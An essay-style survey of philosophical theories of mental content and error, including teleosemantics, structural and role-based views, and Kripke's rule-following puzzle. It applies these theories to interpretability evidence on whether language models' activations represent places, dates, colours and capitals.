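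On the etiological theory of function, a thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its type were kept. A heart pumps blood and also thumps, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. For physiology, Karen Neander (1991) defines a part's function as whatever such parts did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind them. Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, because penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, even though they descend from limbs that selection favoured for it.

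Because an item's function depends on its history, it can have a function it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Saying that it is "supposed to" do so describes its history rather than prescribing what it should do. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that use this difference between working and failing to explain correct and incorrect representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that supporters of these theories seldom restrict functions to those that come from genes. Learning can also give a state a function by preserving it because of what it does.

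The woman at the fence presumably kept her horse-state through childhood because it helped her deal with horses. Cows at night played no part in that, so her thought was false. This also answers Fodor's objection that a cow at night would have set off the state during her lessons, since a cow she never met cannot be part of the reason she kept it. But this answer is weaker than it looks. She kept the state because it responded to horses, but it did so by responding to things that look like horses, just as the dog's cells tracked its body temperature by tracking their own.

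### Dretske on bacteria and learning

Dretske met this problem when he turned to functions himself. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating ("indicating" was his later word for carrying information). This leaves room for error, because a state can fail at its function. His test case was a kind of marine bacterium that needs water without oxygen. It contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull it towards magnetic north and so down to the oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium can swim up and die, which looks like a mistake even though the bacterium has no mind and no designer.

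But the magnetosomes still point along the local magnetic field when the bar magnet is there. If their function is to indicate that field, they have performed it, and the bacterium has made no mistake. Selection favoured them both for following the field and for guiding the bacterium to water without oxygen, because they did the second by doing the first. Giving the bacterium another detector, say for light, would not help, because its state could then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light".

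Dretske concluded that a creature must be able to learn new signs of the same distant condition. If it can keep adding signs without limit, there is no fixed list of nearby conditions for its state to mean, and all the signs have the distant condition in common. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. Like his earlier appeal to learning, his proposal seems to rule out error in innate states.

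In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske apparently stopped requiring learning for all content, but he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. As the philosopher Stephen Stich sets out the account, a state C indicates some condition F, and conditioning then links C to a movement M, so that C causes M because C indicates F. Indicating F then becomes C's function, and C becomes a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

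A rat might be trained to press a lever by getting food when it presses while a lamp is lit. The rat already has an internal state that indicates that the lamp is lit, and the training connects that state to pressing. If a camera flash later sets off the state, the rat presses the lever and is wrong. In another case, the lamp is lit but the experimenter has disconnected the feeder. The rat is then wrong if its state means that food is available, but right if it means that the lamp is lit. During training the state indicated both the lit lamp and the available food, and both help explain why the rat learned to press.

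Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails in ways that point towards a better theory. One weakness is that indication still requires a probability of 1, given suitable background conditions, and few of the signs that animals rely on are that reliable.

### Users and causes

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from what a representation does for the system that uses it, so it does not need signs to be perfectly reliable. She calls the system that makes a representation its producer and the system that responds to it its consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The dive protects them only if there is danger at that place and time, so the splash means danger there and then. In general, some past responses to a representation explain why its consumers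 survived. The representation's content is the condition it had to correspond to for those responses to help in the way they did. Splashes only had to match danger often enough for diving to benefit beavers overall.

Each representation also belongs to a system of related ones. The length and direction of a honey bee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. This rule connects every possible dance with a possible location, including dances that no bee has performed. It helps to separate a dance's content from everything else that success requires. Bees also need oxygen, for example, but they need it whatever the dance, so a dance does not mean that there is oxygen.

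On this theory, the bacteria's magnetosomes represent the distant condition, which is water without oxygen. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* reports Millikan's view that the magnetosomes direct a bacterium away from oxygen, not towards north. Moving north helps the bacterium only if it leads to water without oxygen, so the bacterium that follows the bar magnet has misrepresented where such water is.

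Suppose that a consumer, whose function is to achieve some end, responds to a representation with a certain behaviour. According to Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, the representation stands for the condition that ensures that this behaviour achieves that end. His example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call, which is the right response to an eagle, so the call means "eagle" even if passing clouds often prompt it.

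The end E also need not be survival. A heart's specific function is to pump blood, and it performs that function even if the lungs fail to supply oxygen. Similarly, the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body. A belief that guides a thirsty animal to a stream therefore means that there is water in the stream, not that the water will keep the animal alive.

Neander puts more weight on the causes of a representation. She holds that a sensory system has the function of responding to certain conditions by producing certain states, and that each state represents the condition that is supposed to cause it. If selection favoured a visual system for going into a certain state in response to red, that state means that red is present, and it is false when something other than red causes it.

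Light from a red object also causes the state, so Neander adds a requirement to exclude it. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse, so the state represents the object's colour. The same reasoning applies to the dog, whose cells respond to their own temperature as a means of responding to the body's. Millikan's theory gives the same result, because panting helps only if the body is hot. Several critics doubt that Neander's added requirement fits the rest of her theory or always picks out the right cause, but it shows how a history of selection might distinguish between conditions that correlations cannot.

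### Task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, drops the division into producers and consumers, which is hard to draw in a highly interconnected system such as a brain. He begins with "task functions", which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes just about meets this condition, but one that responds only to temperature does not.

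Something must also have stabilised the outcome, which means that its past results help to explain why the system still produces it. Shea recognises three such processes. Natural selection stabilises an outcome that helped ancestors to reproduce. An outcome can also help an individual organism to persist and so produce it again. In learning from feedback, the system keeps a way of behaving because it had good results before. Shea also allows functions that come from deliberate design.

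Internal states get their content by helping to explain how the system achieves these outcomes. Some states do this by correlating with things outside the system, and others do it because the relations among them mirror relations among external things (see the next section). Critics have asked why these particular outcomes should matter, when a system produces so many. Shea replies that task functions identify which behaviours can count as successes, and that correct representation explains success. On this view, a state can be false only if there is some task at which the system can fail.

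### The frog

The standard test case for these theories is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark things moving across its field of vision. In its natural habitat these are often flies. But the frog will also snap at pellets from an air gun, and philosophers disagree about whether it is then mistaken. Fodor argued that if all the flies around a frog, and only the flies, are small, dark moving things, then selection for catching flies is equally selection for catching small, dark moving things. Neander pointed out that the problem remains even if the two don't always coincide. The frog's detector responded to small, dark moving things, which enabled the frog to catch flies, which gave it food, and every step helps explain why frogs have the detector.

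The table shows what several philosophers think the frog's state means, and whether the state would be accurate on each view when the frog sees an inedible pellet and when it sees a small, dark scrap of meat pulled past on a thread.

| Philosopher | Content of the frog's state | Pellet | Scrap of meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Wrong | Right |
| Papineau | Flying insect | Wrong | Wrong |
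| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Right | Right |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving food | Wrong | Right |
| Manolo Martínez | Fly | Wrong | Wrong |

Dretske's account of 1986 gives the state no determinate content if the frog cannot learn new ways to detect its prey.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 things the frog snaps at are food. If its state means "small, dark, moving thing", the state is true every time and is worth an average of 0.7 meals when true. If it means "food", it is true only 70% of the time but is worth a whole meal when true. Martínez described this trade-off between how often a state is true and how much its truth is worth. Multiplying the two gives 0.7 meals per snap on either reading, so the frog's rate of success gives no reason to prefer one reading over the other.

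Millikan's answer seems to put too many conditions into the content of a state. A fly does a frog no good if it is infected or if a crow is nearby, so the frog's state would seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Neander made the same objection using a male hoverfly chasing a female. Only fertile females that lived to lay eggs helped his ancestors to reproduce, so he would apparently be misrepresenting an infertile one. Millikan replies that the content must also be something that the producer can pick up, and nothing that reaches a frog's eye carries information about infections. Martínez disputes this. The reply also brings Millikan's view closer to Neander's, since the content now depends partly on what the producer responds to.

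Neander thinks it odd to accuse a healthy frog of a mistake when its visual system is working as it should. Her view still allows frogs to misrepresent, because those with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, which are not small, dark moving things. She also argues that her answer fits the science of vision, in which a visual system represents an object's surface features before anything deeper.

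Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu challenges Ruth Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary creatures who are all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. But the kimu would hurry towards a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf, and they may be unable to recognise a snorf at all. Millikan accepts the result. She asks how else an animal could represent something as nutritious, since nobody can see nutritional value.

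Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, proposes that there is no single right answer about what the frog's state means. We already accept that vague words have borderline cases, and he thinks the content of the frog's state is unsettled in much the same way. That would explain why experts who agree on all the biology still disagree about the answer. He argues that human beliefs are more determinate because of their role in inference.

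This is plausible for the frog, since it matters little which description of a reflex we choose. It matters much more for the woman, because if her thought meant only that something horse-shaped was there, she was right. We can accept Neander's view of perception and still say she was wrong. Her visual state accurately represented a large, dark shape, and the error came when she judged it to be a horse, which is roughly where Descartes put it. But Neander's theory is about sensory states, and the judgement needs a theory too. Millikan suggests that people have innate mechanisms for learning to recognise species, and that the function of a concept produced this way is to recognise the species it was developed for. It is less clear how either theory would explain thoughts about democracy or quarks.

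### Failure and falsehood

Teleosemantics has to explain why some failures, unlike a blocked artery, count as misrepresentation. Its best answer is that a state is false when the systems that use it need it to correspond to some condition and it does not. An artery does not need to correspond to anything, so a blocked one is not false. Falsehood in this sense also differs from malfunction, because a broken system can produce a true state. For example, a monkey with damaged eyes that gives eagle calls at random might happen to give one as an eagle passes, and that call would be true.

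Critics such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge object that evolution selects for practical success, not truth. Vervet monkeys might do best to give the eagle call at the slightest sign of danger, since a needless glance upwards does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal. Most calls would then be false even though the system was working well. Papineau answers that a trait need not usually perform its function. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function. False alarms bring the monkeys no benefit, and the calls exist because of the few that were true.

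A false belief can also lead to success by luck. A thirsty monkey sets out for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Papineau says the monkey's thirst has fulfilled its function but the belief has not, because the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

Beliefs that regularly help because they are false are harder for this view to explain. If selection made sick people confident of recovery whatever their chances, the truth of that belief would not explain why people tend to form it. A defender can say that the concepts in the belief, such as recovery, get their content from the many other beliefs in which truth does matter. This is reasonable, but it means a complex belief does not always get its content directly from its own function.

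Burge also objects that these theories imply that representations are almost everywhere. Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have them, and Shea's apparently implies that many plants and bacteria do. Burge thinks that biology can explain just as much without attributing representations in such cases. Some teleosemanticists accept that representations are this widespread, while others have added requirements. Peter Schulte suggests that a sensory system must have constancy mechanisms to represent anything. These mechanisms keep track of properties such as an object's size or colour as distance and lighting change. This requirement would rule out the simplest cases, but it makes the theory more complicated.

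### Whether the theory presupposes what it explains

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how representation began. Wu grants that natural selection involves no meaning, but teleosemantics also requires other parts of the organism to use the selected state in the right way. If that means using the state as a guide to something, Wu says, then the organism already has the content-using organisation whose origin was in question. Wu finds a similar difficulty in Dretske's account of learning, because a rat that learns to press a lever must already have machinery that can acquire representational functions.

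One can build a reply from Papineau's account. He says that a consumer "interprets" a state only in the sense that it acts in a way that suits some condition, and one can describe that action without mentioning content. For example, the magnets in the first bacterium with magnetosomes would have turned it by ordinary physical force. It would then have reached water without oxygen and left more descendants than its neighbours. Nothing in this process uses a state *as* a representation. Later bacteria have magnets because of this history, and teleosemanticists say that only these later magnets have a function and can misrepresent.

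So the theory doesn't seem to be circular for simple representations. But Wu is concerned with more demanding states, which support inference and whose failures count as failures within the system's own organisation. Magnetosomes do not meet that standard, and the story about bacteria does not explain how anything came to meet it. This gap shows that the theory is incomplete, but not that it is circular. A later section discusses the separate question of whether a thinker must be able to recognise its own errors.

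### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors, he has learned nothing, and nobody designed him. On an etiological theory, his organs have no functions, so according to standard teleosemantics his brain states have no content. If he sees a cow in the dark and says "horse", he isn't wrong on this view, because neither the word nor the brain state behind it means anything.

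Millikan accepts this. She is trying to discover what representation is, as chemists discovered what water is, and she thinks our reactions to imaginary cases are a poor guide to that. People in 1700 could have imagined water that was not H₂O, but there could be no such thing. She adds that scientists are interested in groups whose members resemble one another for a reason. Humans are alike because of their shared history, whereas Swampman resembles them by accident. On her view, this is why he is not a member of our species and has no representations.

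*What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, concedes that Swampman is not a counterexample of the usual kind, but uses him to test whether history contributes to psychological explanations. Neuroscientists sometimes find that an animal performs a task just as well without a certain part of its brain, and infer that the part was not contributing to the task. Similarly, psychologists explain what Davidson does by what he represents. If the explanation works just as well for Swampman, who lacks Davidson's history, then history was not contributing to it. The test does not assume that Swampman really has representations.

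The argument challenges Millikan because teleosemanticists themselves say that the role of representation in science should determine what it is. They can reply that history contributes to some explanations. We can predict Swampman's next movement from his present physical state alone, but we need history to explain why his movements suit the world only by chance, while Davidson's suit it because of evolution and learning.

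Shea takes a position between the two. On his view, Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears, but they can acquire it as he acts, gets feedback and learns. This is less counterintuitive than saying he never has thoughts. It still has the odd consequence that his first sentence is meaningless, while a later one spoken in exactly the same way may have meaning.

Other philosophers avoid the problem by making functions depend on present conditions. Cao describes a proposal that a trait's function is what the current environment puts it under selection pressure to do, and the idea extends to learning. On this view, Swampman could have functions from the start, but it becomes harder to distinguish what a trait is for from whatever would be useful for it to do.

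Machine learning researchers also say that their systems have representations, and Landau and Keren (2026) bring Swampman into that discussion in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They mainly criticize the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, AI models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow because they all approximate the same underlying reality. The evidence comes from measuring whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that such agreement doesn't settle what either model represents. For example, two models that both confuse dark cows with horses will agree that the two are similar because they make the same mistake.

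Landau and Keren argue that function could supply what is missing. A theory that based all content on biological evolution would imply that language models have none, since they did not evolve biologically. But Shea's answer to Swampman allows functions to come from learning and from design, so models could have content without an evolutionary past. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what a model's activations do in particular tasks and which other parts of the model use them.

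An ordinary language model differs from Swampman because training adjusted its weights according to the results they produced, and a copy of the file inherits that history. Swampman's counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. It would produce the same text with the same probabilities, but on Millikan's view its activations would represent nothing. If its weights then stayed fixed, it could not acquire content by learning, as Swampman can. A later section examines the open question of which functions training gives a model.

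## The view that meaning lies in internal structure

Some philosophers think that meaning depends more on a system's internal structure than on its history. Some compare internal states to a map, which represents a city because relations among its marks mirror relations among streets and buildings. Others compare them to the terms of a scientific theory, which get their meaning from their connections with one another.

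### Maps and place cells

Suppose a printing mistake puts one bridge on a map of Paris a kilometre too far east. The map is wrong about the bridge, but nearly everything else on it still fits the city. On the map version of the view, a mental error is a local mismatch of this kind. The mismatch comes in degrees, and it doesn't depend on what caused the mark. The mark is in the wrong place because of a printing mistake, but it still means "bridge", not "bridge or printing mistake".

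Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, Paweł Gładziejewski and Nicholas Shea have all defended accounts of this kind, though Shea applies his only to some representations. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the central idea as a mapping from internal states to external things that preserves a pattern of relations. The relations between the internal states can differ from those between the external things. On a contour map, for example, closer lines stand for a steeper hill.

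The best-known biological example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains "place cells". Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to excite each other strongly. The connections among the cells therefore mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the network uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal without the rat moving. If an experimenter puts a wall between two adjacent places while the rat is away, the cells for those places still excite each other. The rat's map is then wrong about that spot, though accurate everywhere else, and the rat may plan a route through the wall.

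The woman at the fence made a different kind of mistake. Everything she knew about horses and cows may have been correct, and she was wrong only about which one she was looking at. She was like a walker who has an accurate map but is wrong about which bridge she is on. A mismatch inside the map cannot explain this kind of mistake, which is one reason Cummins needs targets as well as contents.

### Newman's objection

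A bad map of one town might be an excellent map of another, so something other than how well the map matches a town must determine which town it represents. The mathematician Max Newman raised a general form of this problem in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

A map of a railway line shows four stations in a row, A, B, C and D, with a track between each station and the next. We can pair these stations with a horse, a teapot, the moon and the number seven, in that order, and define a relation that holds between the horse and the teapot, the teapot and the moon, and the moon and seven, but between no other pair. The map then mirrors these four things perfectly. The same method works with any four things, because a relation in the logician's sense is just a set of pairs, and we can choose the pairs to fit.

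This view also fails to account for error. Suppose the map shows the four stations in the wrong order. The letters can be paired with the real stations in 24 ways, and two of these make the map correct, whatever order the stations come in. If matching is all there is to representing, nothing makes the intended pairing the right one, so the map is not wrong.

One could count only natural relations, such as distance or age. That excludes the teapot, but the map would still match four houses on a street, four brothers ordered by age, and four notes of a scale.

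The standard reply is that a match matters only if the system exploits it. O'Brien and Opie write of interpretation and Gładziejewski of guiding action, but Williams finds broad agreement that the system must have some task, and that its success must depend on how closely its internal structure matches the things relevant to that task. The rat's network meets this condition because the rat reaches its food when the connections fit the maze and goes astray when they don't. A match with somebody's four brothers makes no difference to the rat's success.

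Appealing to success answers Newman's objection, but the theory then has to explain what counts as success. The usual explanation is selection and learning, as described in the previous section. Anyone who accepts that explanation also faces the Swampman problem, so structure does not replace history. Structure still adds something, because a history of successful journeys gives the whole network its function, while the structure gives content to each part, including a route the rat has never taken.

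### Meaning as a role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, illustrate the other version with an example from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining them. Most people can say little about what mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about it are not meaningless. On the conceptual role view, a thought gets its meaning from how it connects with other thoughts.

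The same can be true of everyday objects. A country could make its postage stamps from glass, or make them too small to see, and ants might use pheromones as stamps. No physical feature of a stamp seems essential. A stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards became a way to pay, people understood at once that they could buy stamps with them.

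Piantadosi and Hill argue that a language model can learn such connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text. They do not claim that models have everything that human meaning involves. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. They also hold that only the relations among a model's internal states can show what it means, not its architecture, training data or training objective. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their argument as one of three main replies to those who deny that language models grasp meaning, and adds that people do not ground *justice* or *quark* directly in perception either.

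The role view also has difficulty explaining error. The woman in the previous sections believes that horses eat meat. If all her inferences help to fix what she means by "horse", then she means a meat-eating animal, and her belief is true of what she means. Mistaken inferences become part of the meaning, just as mistaken causes do on a simple causal theory. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made the related complaint that no two people would ever share a concept, since no two people draw all the same inferences. A defender can say that only some inferences help to fix meaning, perhaps the one from "horse" to "animal", but philosophers have not agreed on how to pick them out.

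Newman's problem also arises here. Piantadosi and Hill write that a symbol AND means logical conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the appropriate way. The rule for "and" gives TRUE when both inputs are TRUE, and FALSE otherwise. If we swap the labels TRUE and FALSE throughout, the same rule gives FALSE when both inputs are FALSE, and TRUE otherwise, which is the rule for "or". A network that follows the rule has the same internal relations under either reading. To decide between the readings, we have to look at how the system uses the two values, for instance which one leads it to assert a sentence. Gilbert Harman accordingly extended conceptual roles to include perception and action. This makes the view more plausible, but meaning then no longer lies wholly in internal structure.

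### Two conditions for a language model

Williams applies the map version to language models and divides "exploiting" a match into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires the relation among internal states to affect later processing. Shea's example of a relation that fails this test is the colour of neurons. Slight differences in hue between neurons might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to them.

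The other condition, success relevance, is that the system's success must depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance mirror distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those neural distances, their match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Both conditions matter because most of the evidence about language models comes from probes, small classifiers or regressions that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that information is present in a form that something could use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish this usability from actual use. They compare a person with normal vision to one who has just put on prism glasses that flip the image. Both people's visual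 states carry the same information about where things are, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side. We can't explain that mistake without knowing how the rest of the system uses the visual state.

### Colours, places and dates

Researchers noticed suggestive structure in language systems well before today's models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes simple systems that give each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Taking the vector for "Paris", subtracting the one for "France" and adding the one for "Italy" gives roughly the vector for "Rome".

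In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for a match between human colour vision and the representations of colour words in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They took 18 common colour words and located each in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. They then checked whether colours that are closer together in this space have words with more similar activations in the models. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they agree completely. BERT's best layer reached 0.26, which means that the two rankings agree on roughly 63% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. RoBERTa's best layer reached 0.33.

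So these models had learned some of the structure of colour from text alone. But fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, scored 0.23, and one set of counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.17. Much of the match therefore did not require a large language model.

The results for space and time were stronger. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of places, people, works and news stories to existing models, mainly Meta's Llama 2, and recorded the activations. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict each place's coordinates or each item's date, then tested the probes on names they had not seen. The table gives results for the largest Llama 2 model. R² is the share of the variation in coordinates or dates that the probe predicts. An item's error is the share of other items whose predicted positions are closer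 to its true position than its own predicted position is. The error columns give the average over all tested items, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Dataset | R² | Error in the ordinary test | Error with a whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
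| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The last column addresses the possibility that a model encodes only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training examples and produce a good map that was not in the model. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, or one state, borough, century, decade or year in the other datasets. With a whole country missing, the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance level. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right place. They called this weak evidence that the model's activations contain the geometry, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of overlapping regions could produce the same result.

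A probe's score also needs a baseline. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studies a model with internal features for street intersections in Manhattan. A linear readout recovers the intersections' latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, but a readout from an untrained network still reaches 0.534. The paper adds that the high score does not show that the model uses the coordinates. It bases its claim about use on a separate mechanism it calls a "goal compass".

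Gurnee and Tegmark likewise grant that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. They also found single neurons whose activity tracks place or date, and took these as very strong evidence that the models do use it. The correlations alone don't seem to support so strong a claim, since a neuron can track something without affecting the output. Establishing causal sensitivity requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

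### Turning countries into capitals

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) intervened on the activations of GPT2-Medium, a model that was small even for its time. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, the top prediction in its middle layers was at first "Poland". One layer then added a vector to the activations, and the top prediction changed to "Warsaw". The researchers copied that vector and inserted it while the model was processing a meaningless string of words that repeated "China". "Beijing" became the top prediction, although nothing in the string mentioned capitals.

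Across all the countries and territories in the set, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th place to 3rd. It came first in only 21.3% of cases, and the vector had no real effect in about 37%, compared with about 20% for US states. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had not learned some of the rarer capitals. Their method also had a weaker effect on capitals in GPT-J, a larger model. However, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports examples in which a different country-to-capital vector works on GPT-J in ordinary prose. In one, the model with the vector added continues a sentence about a visit to Belarus by placing the speaker in Minsk.

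A single vector can work for many countries only if the step from each country to its capital is similar in the model's activations. The experiment is therefore some evidence, though limited given how often the vector failed, that processing depends on a relation among internal states, which is Williams's first condition. It doesn't show whether that relation matches the one between countries and capitals or the one between the words for them.

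### A map of the world or of the words

Williams presses this second possibility. People write about the world, so patterns in their writing mirror patterns in the world. A model that mirrored only the writing would therefore match the world as a side effect. This resembles the distality problem, with text in place of the retina. Suppose people often mention two distant cities together because of a football rivalry, and a model's activations place them close together. The activations misrepresent the distance between the cities if they are a map of the Earth, but they are accurate if they are a map of how people use the names.

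Recent work has made the rival reading more credible. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, set out to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle, years along a curve and places in something like a map. They began with simple word vectors, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Suppose that, for any two months, this frequency (relative to chance) depends only on the gap between them, so that March and May are related as June and August are. They proved that the vectors must then be built from waves. The slowest wave completes one cycle a year and gives month number *t* the coordinates

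*a* cos(2π*t*/12), *a* sin(2π*t*/12),

which put the twelve months on a circle of radius *a*. Faster waves add ripples. Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve instead. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reports such a curve in a Llama 2 model, for the release dates of songs, books and films.

When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, the months, excluding May, still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Similar patterns appeared inside large language models, though the proofs cover only the simple vectors. Unlike those vectors, a language model can use context, for instance to tell the month May from the verb "may".

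A model needs only to track the statistics of words to acquire this geometry. But those statistics have this shape because the seasons affect what people write, and Karkada and colleagues describe the result as a form of perceptual grounding. We cannot infer from a structure's origin which match the model exploits.

Simple word statistics also seem not to explain everything. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested three sets of fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors for the words in each place name. Probes on these averages missed by a median of about 2,900 to 3,500 kilometres, and within a single country their predictions barely correlated with the true coordinates (0.13 at most). The Llama 2 probe did well on places within the United States. Llama 2 apparently contains finer geographical detail than the fixed vectors, although the two tests are not directly comparable and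 the names of states and counties may have helped the Llama 2 probe. The model could still have learned that detail from subtler patterns in text.

Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes closer to testing success relevance. They trained probes on two models to find the directions in the activations that correspond to latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for a city either towards its true coordinates or away from them and asked the model which country the city was in. Pushing them away made the answers much worse, while pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best. So the models' answers depended on these activations, but the experiment did not test the rival match with word statistics. Williams also objects that both models had only been through pre-training, so their success should perhaps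 be judged by how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true.

He proposes a more direct comparison, using cases where word statistics and geography differ. Writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, separately adjust them to fit the word statistics, and see which change improves performance more. If the model exploits a match with the world, the first change should help more, even when performance is measured by the probability of the next token.

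## The view that only a system answerable for its mistakes has thoughts

If the woman at the fence walks closer, she can see that the animal is a cow and admit that she was wrong. A frog that has just swallowed an air-gun pellet may still snap at the next one. On the theories discussed so far, someone who knows enough about a creature's surroundings, history or internal structure can tell that its state is wrong, even if the creature itself never could. Several philosophers hold that a thinker must also be answerable for its mistakes, meaning that it can recognise them or that they matter to it.

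Defenders of this view disagree about what being answerable requires. Mark Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, says a system must be able to detect its own errors. Donald Davidson, in *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, argues that people who never communicated with anyone would have no basis for the idea of being wrong. Robert Brandom says answerability depends on the commitments that speakers hold one another to, while John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith say that a thinker has to care about getting things right. Davidson and Brandom are responding to a puzzle about what makes an answer wrong, which Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

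### Plus and quus

Kripke set out the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Verheggen summarises it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. A man has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that he should have said 5, because in the past he used "+" to mean quus, not plus. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

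The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the man makes it true that he meant plus. If the man meant quus, 125 is a mistake by his own standard. His past answers fit both functions equally well, and he never told himself that 68 plus 57 should come to 125. *Kripke on Wittgenstein* by Sider quotes a passage in which Kripke points out that he gave himself only a finite number of examples. The man might say he had a general method in mind, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can ask what he meant by "count", which might stand for a procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles.

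Kripke argues that it doesn't help to reply that the man was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked him, because a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are too long to take in before one dies, so many different functions agree on all the sums the man could ever do.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the man carries correctly in small sums but tends to forget to carry when the total passes 100. Asked for 68 + 57, he adds 8 and 7, writes down the 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5, and answers 115. If "+" means whichever function fits his dispositions, it means one that gives 115 for these numbers, so his answer was right. This is the disjunction problem again, with an arithmetic error in place of the cow.

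Asking instead what he would answer with perfect attention and unlimited memory doesn't settle what he means. Some changes to his brain would lead him to give the sum and others would lead him to give something else, and we can call the first kind improvements only if we already know that he means addition. Kripke adds that a disposition is the wrong sort of fact, because if the man meant plus, he *ought* to answer 125, even if he is tired and will say 115.

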